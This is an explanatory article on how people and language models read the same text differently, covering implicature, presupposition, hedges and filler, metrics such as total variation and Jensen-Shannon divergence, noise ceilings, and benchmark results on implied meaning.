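# Measuring where people and language models read the same text differently

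## What does it mean for a person and a model to read a text differently?

People take more from a sentence than its words state. They infer what the writer is hinting at and assuming, judge how sure the writer is, and pass over words that add nothing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read instructions, rules, essays and each other's output on people's behalf, and they may understand the same text differently than people do. A *reading* is what a reader takes a text to mean, as shown by the conclusions the reader draws or what the reader does next. Most of the vocabulary for comparing readings comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use and understand language in context.

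### What a person takes from one short message

Suppose a software engineer writes to a colleague:

> Hi! Just a quick update: some of the tests passed, so it's probably fine to stop checking the logs.

The tests are automatic checks on a program, and the logs are the program's record of events as it runs. Some of what the colleague learns follows from the meaning of the words alone. For example, "some of the tests passed" *entails* "at least one test passed", which means that the second sentence must be true whenever the first is, regardless of any background facts.

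Most colleagues would also conclude that not all of the tests passed. The engineer did not say so, and strictly speaking "some of the tests passed" is still true if every test did. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the classic account of how hearers reach such conclusions. He separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without saying it and can take back without contradiction. Grice argued that hearers can work out implicatures because they presume the speaker is following a *cooperative principle*, which is to contribute what the conversation requires at that point. He divided the more specific maxims under this principle into four groups.

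- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

The engineer wrote "some" in the message. Writing "all" would have been just as easy and would have helped a colleague who has to decide whether to keep watch, so a cooperative writer who knew that all the tests had passed would have written "all". The colleague can therefore infer that the engineer does not believe they all passed and, if the engineer has seen the full results, that they did not all pass. An inference of this kind, from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, is a *scalar implicature*. Without the assumption that the engineer knows the results, the colleague can conclude only that the engineer doesn't know whether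 all the tests passed. The entry *Implicature* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a normal rival reading of "some".

The colleague applies the maxim of Relation to the second half of the message. He assumes that the remark about the logs concerns him and takes it as permission to stop.

The usual test for an implicature is cancellation. The engineer could add "in fact, all of them did", and she would have withdrawn the suggestion without contradicting herself. She could not add "in fact, none of them did". Context can do the cancelling too: if both people know that half the tests are still running, "some passed" no longer suggests that any failed. (Words like "so" and "therefore" are an exception. With "so" the engineer presents the test results as a reason for stopping, and since this is part of what the word means, she cannot take it back so easily. Grice called such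 cases conventional implicatures. The plain term "implicature" refers here to the conversational kind.)

Cancellation need not be all or nothing. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, restate the idea in probabilities. Let $G(b \mid c, u)$ be how strongly the participants jointly hold a belief $b$ after an utterance $u$ in a context $c$. The utterance implicates $b$ when

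$$G(b \mid c, u) > G(\neg b \mid c, u),$$

and a later remark cancels the implicature if it lowers the probability of $b$, even if $b$ stays likelier than not. One weakness of the inequality is that a belief the participants already held before anyone spoke can satisfy it. A colleague who knows that this team's tests never all pass will conclude that some failed whatever the engineer writes, and his conclusion then reveals little about how he reads "some".

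A better-known problem with Grice's scheme is that it also supports conclusions hardly anyone draws. By the same steps, a hearer could argue that "several of the tests passed" is also stronger than "some passed", that the engineer chose not to write it, and that she therefore means fewer than several passed. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infer that the maxims explain implicatures mostly after the fact, and that speakers learn from precedent which ones are customary. If the critics are right, the maxims alone aren't enough to work out how people normally read a sentence, and the way to find out is to ask them.

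The colleague also gathers that somebody has been checking the logs. The engineer doesn't assert this but takes it for granted by using the word "stop", since people can only stop what they have been doing. Something a speaker takes for granted in uttering a sentence is called a *presupposition*. Linguists call the expressions that carry presuppositions triggers, and they are very common in ordinary prose. *Presupposition* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) lists many triggers, including "stop" and "continue", "know", time clauses with "before" and "after", and descriptions that begin with "the". For example, "the logs" presupposes that there are logs and that the colleague can tell which ones.

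Negating a sentence is a test for what it presupposes. "Dana stopped checking the logs" and "Dana did not stop checking the logs" contradict each other, yet both convey that Dana used to check them. Entailments do not survive negation, so only the first sentence entails that Dana no longer checks the logs. The presupposition also survives in a question ("Did Dana stop checking the logs?"), after "if", and under "probably", which is why the colleague infers it from a sentence that only calls stopping "probably fine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises trying several of these frames, because some inferences survive negation but not the other frames. For example, "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

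A speaker can sometimes take back a presupposition, but only when the word or phrase that triggers it is inside a negation or a similar construction. "Dana didn't stop checking the logs, she never looked at them" is fine. Without the negation, "Dana stopped checking the logs, but she had never looked at them" doesn't make sense, whereas "some passed, in fact all did" makes sense with no negation at all.

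By writing "probably", the engineer only partly endorses her own advice. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks how far a speaker commits to a claim. The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term in 1972, according to the bibliographical guide *Hedging Research in Pragmatics*, for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", such as "sort of". The linguist Cruse, in a glossary quoted by hellog, a blog on the history of the English language, instead emphasizes the speaker's commitment. That sense matters most for "probably", "I think" and "as far as I can see". A reader has to judge how strong a hedge is and what it applies to. In the message, "probably" applies to the advice, so a colleague who thought that the tests had only probably passed would have misread it.

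Without the remaining words, "Hi! Just a quick update", the message might strike the colleague as curt, but he would still draw the same conclusions about the tests and the logs. *Filler* is wording that people treat as adding nothing to the content, such as courtesies, emphasis or "let me see". Length is a poor guide to whether a phrase is filler. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" instead of writing that she sang a song. No reader takes the extra words for padding. Grice also thought that hearers may look for a point in surplus information, and that someone who insists too much on being certain can raise the doubt he wanted to settle. He treated politeness as a social maxim outside his four groups, though one that can produce its own implicatures.

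### How a language model takes in text

A language model receives the message as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, one common method leaves most of "Leiden is beautiful in summer" as whole words but splits the rarer name into "Lei" and "den". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and then adjusts those numbers in the light of the other tokens, so that "play" ends up with one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play", as Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, points out. From these numbers the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.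 The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model learns these probabilities by predicting the next token over very large amounts of text. This alone produces a system that can continue documents but is poor at conversation. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with suitable responses, which is called *instruction tuning*, and often on people's judgements of which responses are better. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that the public cared little about GPT-3 until OpenAI released a fine-tuned version as ChatGPT. Schüle holds that this further training mostly controls the output and leaves the model's representation of meaning largely unchanged, but cites other philosophers who disagree.

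The procedure has no separate step that sorts a text, such as the engineer's message, into what the writer said, implied and assumed. If a model treats "some" as suggesting "not all", it does so because of patterns it picked up in training. No step removes the greeting either, so "Hi!" goes into the calculation along with "passed" and "probably", and training determines how much difference each of them makes.

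### Answering and acting

A model's reading of the message can mean either the answer it gives when someone asks what the text means or what it does because of the text. We can test the first by asking the model whether all the tests passed. We can test the second by giving the message to a model that runs the monitoring and watching what it does. It might stop checking the logs at once, or look up which tests failed before it decides. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) studies the second kind of reading for single phrases and calls it *operational semantics*.

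A model could correctly answer that the message suggests some tests failed, and then switch off the monitoring as if they had all passed. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a model defines a concept correctly but then fails to use it. Even a plain answer is less direct evidence of how a model read a text than it seems. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) warn against equating a model's answers to questions about language with the knowledge behind its word probabilities. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) notes that a wrong verdict can come from a wrong judgement or from a sound judgement that the model expressed wrongly.

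Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of how a reader understood a text. A cautious colleague may understand that he has permission to stop checking but continue anyway, and a model may do the same because its developer trained it to be careful. Behaviour depends on aims and habits as well as comprehension, so a difference in behaviour is evidence of a different reading only when the text varies and everything else stays fixed.

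### Which human reading?

People also disagree with one another. If ten colleagues were asked whether the engineer's message means that some tests failed, several would say yes and others would say that it leaves the question open, perhaps because they read her words literally. Researchers ask people questions like this in a task called natural language inference, where the reader decides whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Much work with such data assumes that each item has one correct label. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the disagreement is informative because it can reflect competing interpretations that people hold with confidence.

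People's answers can differ for different reasons. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about how to interpret the sentence. Suppose six out of ten colleagues say some tests failed. All ten may understand the message the same way and think a failure is about 60 percent likely. Or six may take "the tests" to mean the whole set and be sure that some failed, while four take it to mean the tests that have finished so far and are just as sure that the message doesn't establish the results of the rest. People who choose the same label also sometimes understand the text differently, as their explanations in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) show.

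The sensible standard for a model is therefore the *human baseline*, the spread of answers that a sample of people give to the same item. A gap is a departure from that spread. Researchers can measure it by comparing both single answers and whole distributions of answers. Where people split six to four, a model that gives the minority answer has not misread the text. It departs from the baseline if it gives a reading that almost nobody shares, or if it expresses near certainty where people are divided. The baseline describes how people read a text, and they can all be wrong about what the engineer meant.

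### Why the differences matter

Writers choose their words by guessing how readers will understand them, and they learned to guess from other people. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) observes that ordinary language is becoming the main way people operate computers, and that people routinely rely on implicature. An instruction that leaves part of its meaning unsaid works only if the model infers what the writer meant. A misreading can also affect more than a single reply, because some developers train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, one of the methods that Jones and colleagues have in mind, a model edits its own outputs to fit those principles and then trains on the edits. If the model reads a principle in an unexpected way, that reading shapes the next version of the model.

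Regulators and companies that write rules for models face the same difficulty with words such as "reasonable" or "likely", and so do schools that let a model grade essays against written criteria. People who check models often have the reverse problem of interpreting a model's words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read that text with habits they formed by reading human writing. They know roughly how much to rely on a colleague's "probably" or "let me double-check", but the same phrase in a model's reasoning may relate differently to what the model does next.

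## How is a difference between human and model readings measured?

Suppose 100 people read the engineer's message that some of the tests passed. Seventy conclude that not all of them did, and 30 say the message leaves this open. A model reads the same message many times and always concludes that not all the tests passed. If answers are scored against the majority's, the model scores 100 percent and the people average 70 percent. But the model never produces the reading that 30 of the people hold, and its score does not reflect this difference.

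### Comparing distributions

The remedy is to compare the full spread of answers. Let $p$ be the people's shares, (0.7, 0.3), and $q$ the model's, (1, 0). *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.$$

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn the distribution of human answers into the distribution of model answers. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

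*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$, which here is (0.85, 0.15):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i}.$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as $m$ becomes a worse forecast of answers that really follow $p$. The two KL terms come to 0.104 and 0.234, so the divergence is about 0.17 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Natural logarithms would give 0.12 for the same gap, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the logarithms match.)

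The two measures don't always agree. A model that concludes "not all" 40 percent of the time is also 0.3 away from the people in total variation, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.07 bits because it gives some probability to every reading that people hold. Its most frequent answer, however, is the minority answer among people, so it scores zero when compared with the majority answer.

No single person matches the group's spread of readings either. Someone who always concludes "not all" is 0.3 from the group, someone who never does is 0.7 away, and the average over all 100 people is 0.42. A model that always concludes "not all" is therefore closer to the group than its members are on average. A model that stands in for many readers can still reasonably be held to the stricter standard of matching the spread, because its one reading replaces all of theirs.

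### Why human disagreement is signal

If the 30 dissenters were merely careless, the majority answer would be the right target. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether carelessness explains this kind of disagreement. For each of about 500 pairs of sentences, 50 crowdworkers marked on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Careless errors around one true answer should produce a single hump of ratings, so the researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to each pair's ratings and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20 percent had a sizeable second group of ratings. Raters split, for instance, over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

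In a follow-up, raters disagreed more when given more context, with the variance of their ratings rising from 0.34 for bare words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this exploratory because longer texts also demand more of raters. The evidence that raters fell into separate groups, rather than just varying individually, grew between words and sentences but not between sentences and paragraphs, so some of the later increase in variance may well be noise.

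Part of the variation belongs to the readers. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that annotators differ in which labels they favour overall, so a 70/30 split depends partly on who answered. To separate doubt that all readers share from conflict between confident readers, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use a formula. If reader $k$ of $\ell$ gives a reading the probability $x_k$, and the average is $\bar{x}$ with variance $s^2$, then

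$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2.$$

The left side is total disagreement, which is 0.84 when $\bar{x}$ is 0.7. The whole 0.84 is in the sum when readers share the same doubt, and in $4s^2$ when they are all certain but disagree with each other. We can't distinguish these cases from one forced answer per person.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT, an early language model, did not reproduce the spread of human answers, even on items where it got the majority answer right. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open models that write out reasoning before they answer, on sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Accuracy and closeness to the human spread did not always improve together. After reasoning about one set of pairs, Qwen3-30B was less accurate (0.64, down from 0.69) but closer to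 the human spread (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.080, down from 0.093). The researchers then gave each model the others' reasoning. The reasoning text accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in accuracy, but which model answered accounted for 83 percent of the variation in divergence.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, got a less favourable result for reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same bases. On texts that divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18 percent of comparisons. The findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared the same model before and after it reasoned, whereas Ni and colleagues compared models with different training and used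 different tasks, such as spotting hate speech. Writing out reasoning may help a model that training has already made too decisive.

### The noise ceiling

Any sample of people is noisy, so even a perfect model of human readers would not match it exactly. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* defines the *noise ceiling* as the score that such a model would get on the data. Chance alone can produce sizeable gaps. Two groups of ten people drawn from the same population, split 70/30, differ by about 0.16 in total variation on average, and two groups of 100 by about 0.05.

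For ratings, researchers usually split the raters at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings across items. Each half is noisier than the full group, so they correct the correlation $r$ upward with the Spearman-Brown formula, $\rho = 2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.6 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.75 for the whole group. A model that predicted the true average for every item would then correlate with the group's ratings at $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this square root, $\sqrt{\rho}$, as the ceiling for a model's correlation. Some papers, such as *The Grounding Gap* (2026), use $\rho$ itself, which is lower, so a model can reach their ceiling and still correlate less with the group's ratings than the true averages would.

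Using more raters makes the average human rating more reliable, which raises the limit on how closely a model can be shown to agree with it. For the judgements of meaning in *SCRIBE*, a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context. Many studies of implied meaning use far fewer, so their results for single items deserve little weight.

The distance between model and human readings needs to be compared with the distance between people's own readings, using the same measure. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation distance between GPT-5's labels and people's was 0.57, compared with 0.45 between people and 0.75 for a randomized baseline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models and people disagreed mostly on the texts that people also disagreed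 about among themselves. Part of a raw gap therefore comes from ambiguity in the text, and only the excess over human disagreement counts against the model.

### Ways of eliciting a reading

Multiple choice is easy to score, and people and models can answer identical items, but it shows only which of the listed readings someone prefers. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) asked what a speaker meant by saying that Carolyn "had the ability to paint the board". The two options were that she could have painted it but didn't, and that she could and did. Kang concedes that a reader might conclude only that she was able to, which was not an option.

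Listing the readings also helps the reader find them. In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Gemma-4-31B and Command-A, in four Indian languages. In every language, every model did better at picking the intended meaning from four options than at judging whether a statement followed from the text, contradicted it or did neither. This was despite a guess being more likely to succeed with three labels than with four options. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how often a model would arrive at a reading unaided.

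Likelihood ratings measure degree. People use scales differently, so researchers often rescale each person's ratings to the same mean and spread, but this can erase the difference they are looking for. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model both rated sentences with "only" higher than sentences with "even", but the model treated as absolute a difference that people treated as a matter of degree. People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". The model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00, and it gave "only" the top rating every time.

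Correlated ratings can hide other differences too. In *Can LLMs Interpret Figurative Language as Humans Do?*, Bollepally, Sloman-Moll and Yamauchi (2026) had people and four models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions each, such as how sarcastic or how emotional a sentence was. They correlated the ratings, and also computed how far apart each pair of sentences was across all 40 answers and compared these distances between people and models. When models got the same instructions as people, GPT-4's distances for sensible sentences correlated with people's at roughly 0.50 to 0.85, depending on the type of sentence, and Llama-3.2's at 0.10 to 0.35. The distances from two halves of the human group correlated with each other at 0.75 to 0.85.

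Researchers can measure a model's reading more directly by using its probabilities, in one of two ways. They can compute the probability the model assigns to the full text of each interpretation (surprisal is the negative logarithm of such a probability), or they can ask a question and read off the probabilities of all the possible answer tokens from a single calculation. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) illustrates the second method with a model that rates how familiar the word "zucchini" is. The most likely answer is 4 out of 5, but the model gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the average rating is 4.3.

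Each form has a weakness. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that the probability of a full text falls with its length, which puts wordy interpretations at a disadvantage. Token probabilities may not match what the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches in the chat models of the time, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions than token probabilities were.

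Whether probabilities or prompted answers give better results varies from task to task. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models generally showed more knowledge of language in their probabilities than in their answers to questions about it. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on scalar implicatures with Flan-T5 and Qwen2, two older families of small models, and mostly found that prompted answers did better. The correlation between the methods was typically only 0.10 to 0.25. Cho scored a method higher the more often the model drew the implicature, whether or not people draw it that often. In Kang's results, prompted answers were 81 and 86 percent correct, against 44 and 56 percent for probabilities, but Kang used newer models for the answers,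 so the difference may not be due to the method.

For models that don't reveal probabilities, researchers sample many answers or ask the model to state a distribution. Ni and colleagues asked models what proportion of annotators would say yes, and found that these estimates were closer to the human spread than ten sampled answers in over 90 percent of comparisons, but usually worse at predicting the majority label. A stated proportion is also a forecast about other readers, so a model could correctly predict a 70/30 split and still act on the same reading every time. The form of the question affects the answers even in recent models. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking for several weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the ends of the probability scale in all four setups, in one case from 14.4 to 4.2 percent.

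Free-text answers allow readings that no researcher thought to list, but someone then has to interpret them. Singh and colleagues had models translate sentences into English and found that an automatic quality score could fail to flag fluent translations that had lost the implied meaning, so native speakers had to rate the translations. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues avoided free text because such ratings are expensive.

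The remaining design changes or deletes words and checks whether behaviour changes. It doesn't rely on the model to explain how it read the text, so it is the natural way to test instructions and filler. It shows that a phrase affects the model's behaviour, but not how the model interpreted the phrase. It also needs repeated runs, because answers vary by chance. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) compared 20 runs of each question with 20 runs that included irrelevant context. Average accuracy barely changed, but answers to individual questions flipped, and there was almost no overlap between models in which questions flipped. With people, separate groups should read the two versions, because reading one can affect how a person reads the other.

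### Threats to validity and their controls

A model can answer an item correctly without reading the passage. To check for this, researchers can remove the passage and ask the question anyway. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did this with their ImplicatureX data, two models still answered every "some" item correctly. Researchers can also pair each item with one whose correct answer is the literal reading. In Kang's study, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa scored higher than people on the implied meanings of phrases like "had the ability to", but got every literal counterpart wrong.

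Models may also favour whichever option comes first. Researchers can present the options in every order and average the results, or reverse the scale for ratings, as *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* did.

Published test items end up in training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Singh and colleagues had native speakers write 578 new items, which protects against this until a later model trains on them. Cho kept 60 familiar word pairs, such as "good" and "excellent", and generated 100 new sentences for each pair. This guards against memorized sentences, but a model may still know the pairs from textbooks.

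Items that researchers write tend to be tidier than real conversation, so *Implicature in Interaction* limits its claims to its own prompts. A better control is to add naturally occurring text and report those results separately, as Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did with recorded telephone calls.

The people in the baseline may not resemble the people whose reading matters. Bollepally and colleagues recruited 211 undergraduates at one American university, averaging about 19 years old. They are well suited to judging Gen Z slang, but their reading of a contract would be a doubtful standard. Studies should recruit from a text's actual audience and check whether groups within it differ. Simulated participants are a poor substitute. Dong and colleagues found that models told to adopt an identity gave a narrow range of judgements, and had to add a step in which the model first wrote out that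 person's values and concerns.

Finally, some studies use a second model to decide what an answer means, but that model may also read differently from people, which would distort the measurement. Researchers can check for this by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's, including on items where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a model judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 where all five annotators agreed, but about 0.76 where only a plurality did. Adding judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared so many mistakes that they were worth about two independent voters.

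### Scoring above people

On a test with one correct answer per item, a model can outscore people by never taking the reading that a minority of them take. This is how the model in the opening example beats the average person by 30 points. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-flash-1.5 got every literal item in Kang's "some" and "all" set right, while people got 88 percent. Equal average scores would not show that models and people read the items the same way, either. Kang found no significant difference between these two models and people across the whole test, but a study with only 20 people and 36 items could easily miss a real difference. They also made different mistakes, as people had most trouble with roundabout descriptions of causes and the models with phrases about ability.

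*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models read two kinds of conditional sentence. People usually take "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" to mean that they will be paid only if they mow it. "If you're hungry, there are biscuits in the cupboard" is different, because the biscuits are there whether or not anyone is hungry. People in the study drew this second kind of reading about half the time. The models almost never did, because they treated both kinds of sentence alike, which also led them to score well on the ordinary conditionals.

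## Do models infer what a speaker implies but does not say?

Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo will probably take this as a suggestion that he buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, Bo will probably drop the idea. The ImplicatureX data of Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues contain 271 cases like this, each with an utterance, an implicature, and a remark that cancels the implicature. Professional linguists checked the items, and 90 people rated how likely the implied statements were.

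The items come in four types. Forty-six are sentences with "some" from recorded telephone calls. Another 31 are excerpts from the *Wall Street Journal*. In one excerpt, a sentence about new strains implies that Fuji apples keep as long as Granny apples. There are also 144 short written dialogues like the one between Bo and Aya. The last 50 items come from longer stretches of telephone conversation. In one of them, "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker's family plays golf near home.

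Each model read the context and the utterance, then had to answer whether the implied statement was true or false. It counted as recognising the implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising the cancellation if the later remark lowered the probability of "true".

People rated the statements on a seven-point scale, with five raters per item. The researchers counted an implicature as recognised if its ratings were, on average, higher than the raters' usual ratings. The table shows the share of implicatures that people and four of the models recognised. The "statement alone" rows come from a control in which the models received neither the context nor the utterance.

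| | "Some" | Newspaper | Written dialogue | Natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| – statement alone | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| – statement alone | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| – statement alone | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
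| Qwen 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| – statement alone | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The best models match people on what "some" implies and on newspaper text, but not on conversation. On written dialogues, the top model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81 percent and people scored 91. On natural conversation, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the large models, with 60 percent, compared with 78 for people.

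The small Qwen 3 4B, however, matched people on natural conversation, and the Gemma 3 models' scores fell from 70 to 56 to 46 percent as the models got bigger. The scoring may explain these results, because the correct answer is always "true", which favours models that tend to agree with any statement over cautious ones. The smallest Qwen 3 model never preferred "true", so it scored zero on all four types. Small models don't generally do well at this kind of task. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of pragmatic inference in English and Chinese, found mostly low accuracy in four models with three to four billion parameters, particularly on longer dialogues.

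The comparison also holds people to a lower standard than models. To count as recognising an implicature, a model had to judge the statement more likely than not. For a person, even a middling rating of 4 out of 7 could count, because half the items each person rated included a cancelling remark, which lowered that person's average.

### What models answer without the text

The control shows how much a model's answers depend on the text. Many models scored well without the text. This is easiest to understand for "some", since "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is a safe guess whatever the caller said.

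The models differed on the written dialogues. GPT-5.4 Thinking accepted 44 percent of the statements without the dialogue and 81 percent with it, so many of its correct answers depended on what the speakers said. Gemma 3 27B accepted 95 percent without the dialogue and only 67 percent with it. Because the dialogue made Gemma less likely to accept the implied meaning, its score of 0.67 is poor evidence that it inferred anything from the conversation.

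People probably also find some of these statements plausible in advance, but the researchers didn't ask them to rate the statements alone. An older study, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), did test people this way, asking thirty participants to work out what Bob meant by "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" without the surrounding story.

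### Taking an implicature back

Models come closer to matching people when a speaker withdraws an implicature. In natural conversation, people's ratings fell after the cancelling remark for 92 percent of items. The best model, Qwen 3 14B with reasoning on, lowered its probability for 88 percent. GPT-5.4 Thinking did so for only 36 percent, and for 50 percent when the speaker explicitly denied the implied statement.

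Much of GPT-5.4's deficit may come from the measurement. OpenAI's models didn't provide probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. If all ten answers were "false" before the cancelling remark, the estimate could not fall, and the item counted as a failure. This could have happened often, because GPT-5.4 Thinking rejected most of the natural implicatures even before the remark.

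A stricter score counts an item only if a person or model accepts the implicature and then lowers its probability after the cancellation. For natural conversation, people met this standard on 72 percent of items and Qwen 3 32B, again with reasoning, on 40 percent. For written dialogues, the figures were 90 and 76 percent.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tried follow-up remarks that supported the implicature or were irrelevant to it. GPT-5.4 Thinking kept its answer after 96 percent of the irrelevant remarks in natural conversation, but raised its probability after only 32 percent of the supporting ones. The researchers conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. But a model passes the test with irrelevant remarks if its answer stays on the same side of 50 percent, whereas the test with supporting remarks requires the probability to move. For example,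 the smallest Qwen 3 model never preferred "true", and it kept its answer after every irrelevant remark.

### Inferring too little and inferring too much

ImplicatureX can show that a model misses an implicature but not that it reads too much into an utterance, because it offers only statements that the linguists accepted. Two other studies can detect both kinds of error, and they reach opposite results.

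In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026), Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini listed everything they could infer from 30 sentences. The models wrote each piece of information as a triplet, such as (bracelet, belongs to, Jill), then reviewed their own inferences and rejected those that the sentence didn't support. People judged whether the same triplets were stated in the sentence, deducible from it, or wrong.

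On the 15 sentences about social situations, the models were much stricter than people. Mistral rejected 22.5 percent of its own triplets as wrong, while people rejected 7 percent of them. When asked how two events were related in time, the models answered that there was no clear relation a third of the time, and people did so 7 percent of the time. People also proposed many inferences that the models had missed. They made a median of 13 additions to Mistral's nine triplets, but about 34 students read each sentence, and no single reader would have thought of all the additions.

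The difference in strictness was not significant on the other 15 sentences, which were shorter and more factual. This was mainly because people rejected 15 percent of GPT-4o mini's triplets on these sentences, compared with 1.5 percent on the social ones. De Santis and colleagues suggest that short factual sentences give readers less information to work with. But students judged the social sentences and paid online workers judged the factual ones, so the two groups may have had different standards. The models were also strict partly because they were instructed to challenge their inferences and given examples of what to discard.

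Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, found that models went beyond what people infer. They put the same question in different situations. When a timid guest asks a host sitting by a draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?", most people hear a request to close the window. In another situation, the same question could be an offer to turn on the heater. A reader sees one situation and picks the implied comment from five options, each of which would fit the question in some situation.

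Most of the 12 models scored about 60 percent on 400 hard items, where the correct answer was the one people agreed on. People averaged 89 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models at 67 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65 percent and GPT-5 scored 62 percent.

Models repeatedly made the error of assuming hostility. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models also gave too much weight to details. In another example, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks whether the child could turn the volume down. People took this as a request to do so, but a model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing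 for ignoring the child's love of music.

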